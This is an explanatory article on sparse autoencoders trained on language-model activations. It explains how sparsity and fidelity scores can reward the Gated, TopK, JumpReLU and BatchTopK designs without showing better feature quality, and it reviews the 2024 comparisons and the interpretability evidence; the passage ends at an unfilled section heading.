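# Sparse autoencoder designs that raise sparsity and reconstruction scores at the expense of feature quality

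## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how is one scored?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Activations are the numbers the model computes at some point in its processing, and the autoencoder rewrites them as a sum of a few components from a long list. Researchers hope that each component on the list will match a single concept, such as Arabic script or the country a city is in, so that a person can tell what the model is representing. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network by breaking its computation into parts.

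*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues), both published in late 2023, established the use of sparse autoencoders on language models. Researchers have since proposed many designs, which they usually rank by how accurately each one reconstructs the model's internal activations using only a few components at a time. This ranking doesn't measure whether the components match concepts.

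### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many autoencoder studies use, the activation passed between layers has 2,304 numbers.

In some parts of a model, each number in an activation is the output of a single neuron. These numbers can occasionally be interpreted one at a time, but more often the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found one in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

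The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They assume that a model represents each feature as a direction in activation space. If several features are present on a token, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A model can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap somewhat. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the activation also points slightly along the directions of others, as if they were faintly present too.

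Interference does less harm when features are rare, because overlapping features seldom appear on the same token. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

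In the pentagon, neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, on each of its two neighbors. It registers at about −0.81 on the two far directions, but the network can remove those values with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Frequent features would run into this interference constantly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore describes rare features as the natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need directions with less interference.

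Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in toy networks and said they did not know how far their results would generalize to large ones. They also had trouble defining a feature. "A property that humans understand" seemed too narrow, since a model might use a property that nobody understands yet. They leaned toward "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron," but admitted that this is slightly circular. Their clearest intuition was that cat and car are two features, while cat-plus-car is a mixture of features and not a feature itself.

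### The autoencoder and its loss

If each activation is a sum of a few hidden directions, the problem is to recover those directions from the activations alone. Cunningham and colleagues describe the goal as finding a dictionary of vectors that includes a close match for every direction the model uses. This is a known problem called sparse dictionary learning. Sparsity makes it possible to solve, even though 2,304 numbers are not enough on their own to determine tens of thousands of unknowns. If nearly all the unknowns are zero, there may be only one small set of directions that adds up to the activation.

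A sparse autoencoder solves this problem approximately, using little compute. Bricken and colleagues chose it over more powerful algorithms partly because it can handle very large datasets (they trained on 8 billion activations) and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find structure that the language model itself cannot use.

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a list of latents, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the latents back into an approximate activation:

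$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The activation $x$ has $n$ numbers, and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. The vector $z$ holds the latents. Its length $M$, called the width of the autoencoder, is normally much larger than $n$. Bricken and colleagues, for example, tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on activations of 512 numbers. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a weight matrix with $M$ rows and $n$ columns, $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a weight matrix with $n$ rows and $M$ columns, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constant offsets. Training sets all four. The ReLU makes each latent $z_i$ either zero or positive, and a latent "fires" on a token when it is positive.

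The decoder is easier to picture as a sum. Write $d_i$ for column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Then

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_M d_M .$$

Each latent has one decoder direction, $d_i$, and when it fires it adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction. Ideally, $d_i$ is the direction of some feature in the language model and $z_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present.

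The original training objective, which both founding papers used, is a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each number in the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the latents and $\lambda$ is a weight the researcher chooses. Training to reduce the first term makes the reconstruction more accurate. Because the penalty grows with how strongly each latent fires, training also tends to keep a latent at zero unless its firing reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty.

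Ideally, the penalty would be the number of latents that fire. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that gradient-based training cannot optimize this number directly. Training follows the slope of the loss, and a count has no slope because a latent that fires a little less still counts as one until it stops firing. The L1 sum does have a slope, so it serves as a substitute. However, it penalizes how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires, a side effect that the later Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK designs try to avoid.

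The L1 penalty can also be lowered without making the autoencoder any sparser. Doubling the length of $d_i$ and halving $z_i$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the latent's contribution to the penalty, and this can be repeated indefinitely. The standard remedy is to keep every decoder direction at length 1.

### Sparsity, fidelity and the frontier

Once training is over, researchers score the result on two counts, sparsity and fidelity.

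The measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token. An autoencoder with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 50 uses fewer than one in a thousand of them per token on average. A lower L0 means greater sparsity, so a person has fewer latents to read for each token.

Fidelity has several measures. The plainest is the squared error from the loss, averaged over many tokens. Its drawback is that it depends on how large the activations are, which varies between layers and models. Variance explained corrects for this:

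$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over tokens, and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the mean squared error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and this constant guess scores 0.

Both of those measures treat an error as equally bad wherever it falls, although the language model may be sensitive to some errors and indifferent to others. Loss recovered takes this into account. The researcher runs the language model on ordinary text, replaces the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, lets the model carry on from there, and checks how well it still predicts the next token. The yardstick is cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. In the notation of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025),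 in *SAEBench*,

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss when the researcher replaces the activation with zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and an autoencoder that outputs only zeros scores 0.

Loss recovered can make an autoencoder look better than it is. The bottom of the scale is the model's loss when its activations are replaced with zeros, which usually ruins its predictions, so reasonably good autoencoders all score near the top. Suppose the loss is 2.5 for the original model, 10 with zeros, and 2.8 with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Loss recovered is then (10 − 2.8) / (10 − 2.5), or 0.96. Yet a rise of 0.3 in cross-entropy means that the model gives the correct token about a quarter less probability than before, taking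 a geometric average.

A fidelity score is hard to interpret without the matching L0, because almost any autoencoder reconstructs better if more of its latents can fire. Researchers therefore plot fidelity against L0, with each trained autoencoder as a point. They train each design several times with different settings, such as a larger $\lambda$ for a lower L0, and the curve through the best points is the design's frontier. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six values of L0 between 20 and 640 for every design and width.

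Frontiers normally rise to the right, and the better of two designs is the one whose curve lies above and to the left. At a given L0, the higher curve reconstructs more accurately with the same number of active latents. At a given accuracy, the curve further left uses fewer active latents. For example, one design might explain 90% of the variance at an L0 of 40 while another needs an L0 of 80. The comparison is only fair if the designs have about the same width, training data and compute. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on L0. Such plots remain standard. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to evaluate autoencoders for the Qwen3 models, tracking variance explained and the change in the model's loss as L0 varies.

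### What the frontier leaves out

Researchers rank designs this way because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. With such a list, they could check each latent directly instead of relying on reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had spent "quite some time" looking for a single number to guide their work, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, and had found nothing satisfactory. They tried measuring the total information in the autoencoder and its errors, but this did not generally correlate with how interpretable the latents seemed. They ended up combining several methods: inspecting latents by hand, checking how often latents fired, measuring reconstruction error, and experimenting on toy models built with known features.

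A program can compute sparsity and fidelity for any autoencoder, without labels. There is also a decent argument for using them as scores. If activations really are sparse sums of features, then a dictionary of the true features should reconstruct them well with few latents. But a wrong dictionary can do this too, so good scores don't show that the autoencoder has found the true features.

People want autoencoders with high feature quality, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) defines as how far the latents' directions align with semantically meaningful features. A latent should also fire at the right times. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scores both direction and firing on artificial data whose features are known. It compares each latent's decoder direction with the feature it matches best, then measures how often that feature is present when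 the latent fires (precision) and how often the latent fires when the feature is present (recall).

Bricken and colleagues had looked at the same two properties in a real model, under the names specificity and sensitivity. One latent in their autoencoder responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, so the latent is fairly specific. It is less sensitive. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. A person who used the first latent as an Arabic detector would miss those cases, but the reconstruction need not be any worse, because the second latent can supply whatever the first leaves out.

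Karvonen and colleagues imagine an extreme case, an autoencoder with infinite width and an L0 of 1. It could have a separate latent for every activation that ever occurs, with a decoder direction pointing exactly at that activation. One latent would fire on each token, and the reconstruction would be perfect. This autoencoder would sit in the top left corner of the plot, ahead of every real design, but it would explain nothing. Each latent would only identify one whole activation, so we couldn't use it to tell which features the activation contains or what it shares with others.

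Real autoencoders are far too narrow for this. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs at widths of roughly 4,000 to 65,000, on 500 million tokens. But an autoencoder can do the same thing to a lesser degree, for instance by giving a common combination of features its own latent, and neither axis of the plot would show the problem. Principal component analysis, a standard way of re-expressing data along new axes, also reconstructs perfectly if it keeps all its components, but its L0 is then about 2,304 on Gemma-2-2B, so it rightly scores poorly on sparsity. The frontier therefore shows when a description isn't sparse, but not when a sparse description is in the wrong terms. Karvonen and colleagues call it "necessary but not sufficient", which seems right, because an autoencoder that reconstructs poorly leaves part of the activation unexplained, whatever its latents mean.

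### Tests of feature quality

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so most tests of feature quality use concepts that people have already labeled, such as professions or languages. As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, these tests therefore examine only a fraction of an autoencoder's latents. *SAEBench* collects eight measures, including loss recovered. Six of the others come up repeatedly in debates about designs, and several use a probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect a labeled concept from activations or latents.

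Automated interpretability tests whether a latent has a meaning that can be put into words. A language model reads passages on which the latent fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict which passages in a new set will make the latent fire. The score is the judge's accuracy.

In k-sparse probing, the tester takes a labeled concept, finds the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it, and trains a probe on those latents alone. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means one latent captures the concept by itself. *SAEBench* draws its tasks from five datasets, and Chanin describes a later variant that uses 113.

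The absorption score detects when a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. In the post that first released *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) give the example of a latent for "starts with S" that does not fire on the word "short" because the latent for "short" already contains the S direction. The test finds the main latents for each first letter and measures how much of the letter's representation comes from other latents. A high score is therefore bad, although the 2025 paper plots one minus the score so that higher is better.

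RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, tests whether one can change a single fact about something without changing other facts about it. The tester replaces the values of selected latents on the token "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo" and lets the model continue. The score averages whether the model now places Paris in Japan and whether it still gives French as the language spoken there.

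Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the probe conflates profession with gender. The tester then sets the latents most associated with gender to zero. The score is how much this improves the probe's accuracy at telling professions apart on balanced data, as a share of the improvement that a probe trained directly on profession would achieve.

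Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, with a separate probe for each. The tester zeroes the latents most relevant to one class and compares the damage to that class's probe with the average damage to the others. A large difference suggests that each class has its own latents. In both SCR and TPP, the tester chooses how many latents to zero, and Karvonen and colleagues try values from 5 to 500.

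## How do Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders improve the score?

Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere proposed all four designs in 2024. All four keep the original autoencoder's decoder and change how the encoder decides which latents fire. A ReLU encoder trained with an L1 penalty makes active latents too small, and it can't remove weak false firings without shrinking the true ones further. Both faults lower fidelity at a given L0, and the new designs improve the score by addressing them.

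### Shrinkage and false firings

A latent's pre-activation, $u_i$, is the number that the encoder computes for it before applying the ReLU.

Shrinkage comes from the L1 penalty. Suppose an activation contains a single feature at strength $g$, and one latent has exactly the right decoder direction. If that latent takes the value $a$, the loss is

$$(a - g)^2 + \lambda a$$

which is lowest at $a = g - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $g$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 2.0 comes out as 1.5, and a feature of strength 0.5 disappears. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived this result and pointed out that the penalty takes the same amount off every active latent, however strong the feature. They also trained ReLU autoencoders on the six layers of Pythia-70m, a very small open model. In five of the layers, the reconstructions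 were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the activations.

Wright and Sharkey tried to repair this after training by scaling up each latent. They kept the encoder and decoder fixed and trained one multiplier per latent, without any penalty, but the squared error fell by only about 6%. One reason is that a single multiplier can't undo a subtraction at every activation strength. If 0.5 has been subtracted, multiplying by 4/3 restores 1.5 to 2.0 but raises 3.5 to 4.67 instead of 4.0.

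False firings are the second fault. Because features overlap, other features on a token can push a latent's pre-activation above zero when its own feature is absent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the paper that introduced the JumpReLU autoencoder, illustrate the resulting dilemma with a toy model. Suppose the pre-activation reaches 0.5 when the feature is absent and 2.0 when it is present. The encoder can then produce the following values:

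| Encoder | Feature absent | Feature present |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| ReLU with the bias lowered by 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |

A plain ReLU keeps the false firing, which raises L0 and adds something to the reconstruction that isn't in the input. Lowering the bias removes the false firing but also reduces the true one by 0.5. A threshold sets values up to 0.5 to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. All four newer designs use some form of threshold.

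Thresholds can help even an ordinary ReLU autoencoder. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that training one with a weak L1 penalty and then discarding its weakest activations sometimes worked better than reaching the same L0 with a stronger penalty.

### What a firing costs

Both faults arise because the L1 penalty grows with the size of each firing. A latent at 2.0 adds $2\lambda$ to the loss and a latent at 0.5 adds $0.5\lambda$, so four weak false firings add no more than one strong true one. An L0 penalty adds $\lambda$ for each firing, whatever its size. A fixed limit of $k$ active latents adds no penalty, but each firing takes up one of the $k$ places, whatever its size. Neither method discourages a latent that fires from firing at full strength.

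Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show how these ways of limiting sparsity lead to different encoders. Take a latent with pre-activation $u$, and choose the value $v \geq 0$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v - u)^2 + \lambda R(v)$$

where $R$ is the penalty. The solution is known as the proximal operator of the penalty.

- With an L1 penalty, $R(v) = v$, and the best value is $u - \lambda$, or zero if that is negative. This is a ReLU with a shift. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it turns 2.0 into 1.5.
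- With an L0 penalty, keeping the latent on costs $\lambda$ and turning it off costs $u^2/2$. The best choice is to keep $u$ unchanged if it exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ and otherwise to output zero. At $\lambda = 0.125$ the threshold is 0.5, and 2.0 stays 2.0.
- With a limit of $k$ active latents and no other penalty, the best choice is to keep the $k$ largest positive pre-activations unchanged.

The last two rules are the activation functions of JumpReLU and TopK. The calculation treats each latent separately, as if decoder directions didn't overlap, so it is a first approximation to the best sparse description of an activation. Zhu and colleagues derive the encoder as a single step of a longer procedure that would correct for overlaps in later steps. The calculation still explains why the L1 penalty shrinks latents and the other two limits don't. All three limits favor describing a token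 with few latents, however many features the token contains.

### Gated autoencoders

The encoder has two jobs, deciding which latents fire and estimating how strongly. As Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues argue in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, only the first job needs a sparsity penalty, and in the second the penalty merely introduces error. Their Gated autoencoder therefore computes two numbers for each latent, a gate value and a magnitude:

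$$\pi = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The latent takes the value $m_i$ if $\pi_i$ is positive and zero otherwise. In the example above, a bias can lower the gate's values to 0 and 1.5, so that only the true firing passes and its magnitude stays at 2.0.

Two separate encoders would add many parameters, so the two paths share most of their weights. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ times a learned positive factor. The Gated design then needs only two extra numbers per latent, and its encoder becomes equivalent to one that applies a threshold to each latent. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders therefore compute the same kind of function and differ mainly in how they are trained.

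The gate's output is a yes or no, so, like a count of active latents, it gives training no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this with a loss of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)) \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the usual squared error. The second applies the L1 penalty to the positive gate values, which do have a slope. On its own, this penalty would only push the gates shut, so the third term penalizes the error of a reconstruction made from the gate values themselves. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it can change the gate but not the decoder directions.

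A reader of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' post about the design noticed that the second and third terms together are the original autoencoder's loss, applied to the gate. The gate values therefore shrink just as the old latents did. This no longer matters much for the reconstruction, because the autoencoder uses only their sign. But the L1 penalty still influences which latents fire, and it is still larger for selecting a strong feature than a weak one. The extra reconstruction also raises the compute for a training step by half, although generating the language model's activations often takes most of the time.

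### TopK autoencoders

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether. Their TopK autoencoder, based on a 2013 design by Makhzani and Frey, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the others to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

The main loss of a TopK autoencoder is just the squared error, so nothing shrinks the latents. The researcher sets L0 by choosing $k$, instead of trying several values of $\lambda$ to see what L0 each one produces. The threshold is implicit and varies by token, falling between the $k$-th and the next largest pre-activation.

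A latent that never enters the top $k$ receives no training signal from the squared error, and large autoencoders tend to accumulate such dead latents. Gao and colleagues, who counted a latent as dead if it hadn't fired for 10 million tokens, saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. To prevent this, they initialized each latent's encoder weights to point the same way as its decoder direction. They also added a small auxiliary loss that trains the most promising dead latents, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the part of the activation that the autoencoder missed. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and reconstructed activations from GPT-4.

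TopK's main limitation is also its fixed number of latents per token. A token that carries little information gets as many latents as one that carries a lot. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably suboptimal and said it would be better to limit the average number across tokens. They also found that the autoencoder becomes tuned to the $k$ it was trained with. Reconstruction keeps improving with slightly more latents after training, but gets substantially worse with many more. Training on a weighted sum of two losses, one with $k$ latents and the other with $4k$, fixed this but made reconstruction at $k$ slightly worse.

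### JumpReLU autoencoders

A JumpReLU autoencoder has an explicit threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent. The latent takes the value $u_i$ if $u_i$ is greater than $\theta_i$, and is zero otherwise. The loss penalizes the number of latents that fire:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

Here $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero latents on the token. As with the gate, this loss provides no gradient for the thresholds, because slightly changing a threshold almost never changes which latents fire on a given token.

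The way out is to consider the average loss over many tokens. A few tokens always have a pre-activation very close to the threshold, and a slight rise in the threshold switches those firings off. The average loss therefore changes smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out its slope:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid u_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

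$I_i$ is how much the squared error rises when latent $i$ stops firing. The formula averages it over tokens where the pre-activation is right at the threshold. Each lost firing also lowers the sparsity penalty by $\lambda$. The last factor, $p_i(\theta_i)$, is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which determines how many firings a small change in the threshold would affect. For example, if a firing at the threshold reduces the squared error by 0.03 on average and $\lambda$ is 0.05, the slope is negative, so training raises the threshold until firings there reduce the error by 0.05 on average.

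In practice, training has to estimate this slope from a batch of a few thousand tokens. It uses only those tokens whose pre-activation lies within a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold, and for each latent computes

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{|u_i - \theta_i| < \varepsilon/2} (I_i - \lambda)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. A very narrow window contains few tokens and gives a noisy estimate, while a wide one includes tokens that aren't really marginal. Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on a width of 0.001, after scaling the activations to have an average squared length of 1.

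They implement this with a straight-through estimator, a common method for training networks that contain a step. The autoencoder uses the true step when it computes its output. When the training software works backward through the network to find slopes, it replaces the step's slope, which is zero almost everywhere, with an artificial one that is nonzero inside the window. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that this substitution yields exactly the estimate above. Anthropic later published a different way to train the same kind of encoder.

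The L0 penalty acts only on the thresholds, so the encoder weights and decoder directions learn only to reduce the squared error, as in TopK. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token and doesn't need to sort the pre-activations. With the basic penalty, however, the researcher has to find the $\lambda$ that gives the desired L0. An alternative penalty in the same paper, $\lambda(\lVert z \rVert_0 / L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, steers training toward a chosen L0 and gave a similar frontier.

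### BatchTopK autoencoders

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) retains TopK's direct control of L0 but lets the number of active latents vary by token. During training, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $n$ tokens and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the squared error plus TopK's auxiliary loss for dead latents.

BatchTopK can reconstruct a batch more accurately than TopK with the same average number of latents. For example, suppose the budget is two latents per token, and the pre-activations are 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 0.4 on one token and 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on another. TopK keeps 3.0 and 2.5 on the first token and 1.0 and 0.3 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which gives three latents to the first token and one to the second. If the decoder directions are at right angles and the pre-activations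 are accurate, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the pre-activations left out, which is 4.21 for TopK and 0.30 for BatchTopK.

This rule makes a token's latents depend on the other tokens in the batch, which would be inconvenient for studying a single sentence. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule with a fixed threshold after training. The threshold is the average, over many batches, of the smallest value that BatchTopK kept in each batch. The finished autoencoder then has a JumpReLU encoder with one threshold shared by all latents.

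The trained autoencoders do vary the number of active latents from token to token. In one example, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

### The frontier comparisons of 2024

Each paper compared its design with earlier ones, on its own choice of models and with its own training runs.

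Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated autoencoders against ReLU ones on a one-layer model, on five layers of Pythia-2.8B and on four layers of Gemma-7B. For the two larger models, they reconstructed three kinds of activation at each layer: the outputs of the attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, and the residual stream, which carries information between layers. To equalize the training compute, they gave the ReLU autoencoders 50% more latents. Gated autoencoders had the better frontier almost everywhere, and at many sites they needed only half the L0 for the same loss recovered. The runs on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B show the size of the difference:

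| Design | Width | L0 | Loss recovered | Rise in the model's loss | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 196,608 | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gated | 131,072 | 28.5 | 98.58% | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Gated | 131,072 | 12.3 | 97.14% | 0.49 | 1.00 |

At an L0 of about 28, the Gated autoencoder does half as much damage to the model's predictions as the ReLU autoencoder, although loss recovered rises by less than two percentage points. It can also match the ReLU autoencoder's damage with fewer than half as many latents. The last column measures shrinkage with $\gamma$, which is below 1 if the reconstructions are systematically too small. $\gamma$ is a better measure than the plain ratio of lengths that Wright and Sharkey used, because an imperfect reconstruction tends to be shorter than the activation even without shrinkage.

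Some gaps in these results are mostly due to failed training runs rather than the encoder's design. On the residual stream at layer 27, a Gated autoencoder recovered 85% of the loss at an L0 of 26, while a ReLU autoencoder recovered 47% at an L0 of 28. But fewer than 2% of the ReLU autoencoder's latents were still alive, compared with 32% of the Gated one's.

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues compared TopK autoencoders with ReLU, Gated and ProLU, another thresholded design from 2024. At a width of 32,768, TopK had lower squared error at a given L0 than ReLU and ProLU and was about level with Gated. They also measured the effect on the model's predictions at a width of 131,072, and there TopK did best. Its lead over ReLU also grew with width.

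The JumpReLU comparison used layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, with the same three kinds of activation and about 131,000 latents per autoencoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained every autoencoder on 8 billion tokens, by which point the training curves had flattened. They also tried a second version of the Gated loss that largely avoids dead latents, so that Gated wouldn't lose just because of them. At a given L0, JumpReLU consistently damaged the model's predictions less than Gated, and it matched or slightly beat TopK. The researchers called it "a mild improvement" over existing methods.

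Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, at widths from 3,072 to 24,576, and on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at a width of 16,384. They used 1 billion tokens and set $k$ to 16, 32 or 64. BatchTopK generally did better than TopK on both models. It also beat JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower squared error than JumpReLU at every level but did less damage to the model's predictions only at $k = 16$. This is weak evidence for ranking BatchTopK against JumpReLU, because there were only three JumpReLU runs per model and the L0 values only roughly matched.

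Taken together, the papers support a large gain from ReLU to any of the newer designs and much smaller differences among those.

### How much of the gain comes from better directions

People want autoencoders for their latents, so it matters whether a better frontier comes from decoder directions that fit the activations better or only from better use of similar directions. Removing shrinkage can't account for most of the gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze all the directions of a trained ReLU autoencoder for the one-layer model and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to Gated. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on ReLU and TopK, fixing which latents fired on each token and searching for the values that minimized the squared error. The ReLU latents' values rose on average, as expected if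 the penalty had shrunk them, while the TopK latents' values did not. Even with the best values, ReLU closed only part of its gap to TopK.

The rest must come from the choice of which latents fire, from the decoder directions, or from both. To separate these, Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the trained encoders of Gated and ReLU autoencoders and used a slower but more powerful search algorithm to choose the latents for each activation. The result then depends only on how good the decoder directions are. Gated directions did slightly better at most sparsity levels, and the best Gated set was only marginally better than the best ReLU set. The search also improved on the Gated encoder much less than on the ReLU encoder. This suggests that much of the gain comes from choosing more suitable latents for each token from a similar dictionary, though the researchers also credit better directions.

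### The original evidence on feature quality

Three of the four papers checked whether the better frontier had made the latents harder to interpret.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated autoencoders in a blinded study. Raters looked at a dashboard for each latent, mainly at the passages where it fired most strongly, and judged whether the latent was interpretable. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than ReLU latents, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A test for a Gated advantage narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that the two designs were similarly interpretable. All the raters were authors or colleagues, and a technical problem revealed the site of Gemma-7B's attention latents to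 them.

In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents in much the same way. They selected 81 autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, with L0 values close to 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from every autoencoder, for 405 judgments in total. The raters saw passages from the full range of a latent's firing strengths and decided whether the latent mostly represented one thing. The three designs received similar ratings.

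The same paper also used automated ratings, which allowed a much larger sample of 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders. Google's Gemini Flash model was given passages on which a latent fired, with the strength of each firing, and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the latent's strength on every token of the same passages, with the true values hidden. The average correlation between predicted and true strengths was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated, but scores varied far more among latents of the same design than between designs. An autoencoder with random weights scored markedly worse, though still above zero.

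These ratings are good evidence that a typical latent in the newer designs fires on passages with something in common, but much weaker evidence about the other parts of feature quality. The raters and Gemini Flash saw passages where the latent fired, so they had little chance to notice cases it missed. A latent for "starts with S" that doesn't fire on "short" would still look clear. So would a latent that fires only on blue squares, even if the model represents blue and square separately. Because the latents were sampled at random, raters were also unlikely to see any of the few that fire on a large share of tokens.

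Gao and colleagues used different tests and found some advantage for TopK over ReLU. In one, they took 61 labeled classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each label. TopK latents generally predicted the labels better at a given L0. They acknowledge that this test relies on strong assumptions about which features a model should have.

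In another test, a program described each latent by the short token patterns that made it fire. The share of firings these patterns accounted for was over 1.5 times as large in TopK autoencoders as in ReLU ones. Gao and colleagues took this as evidence of fewer spurious firings, which fits the threshold explanation, since TopK discards weak firings. But when a pattern appeared in new text, TopK latents were slightly less likely than ReLU latents to fire on it. The patterns may be too broad, or the latents may miss some of the cases they should fire on.

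Bussmann and colleagues did not test how interpretable BatchTopK latents are. They expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the two designs are so similar.

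## Why do some higher-scoring designs have more latents that fire on a large share of tokens?

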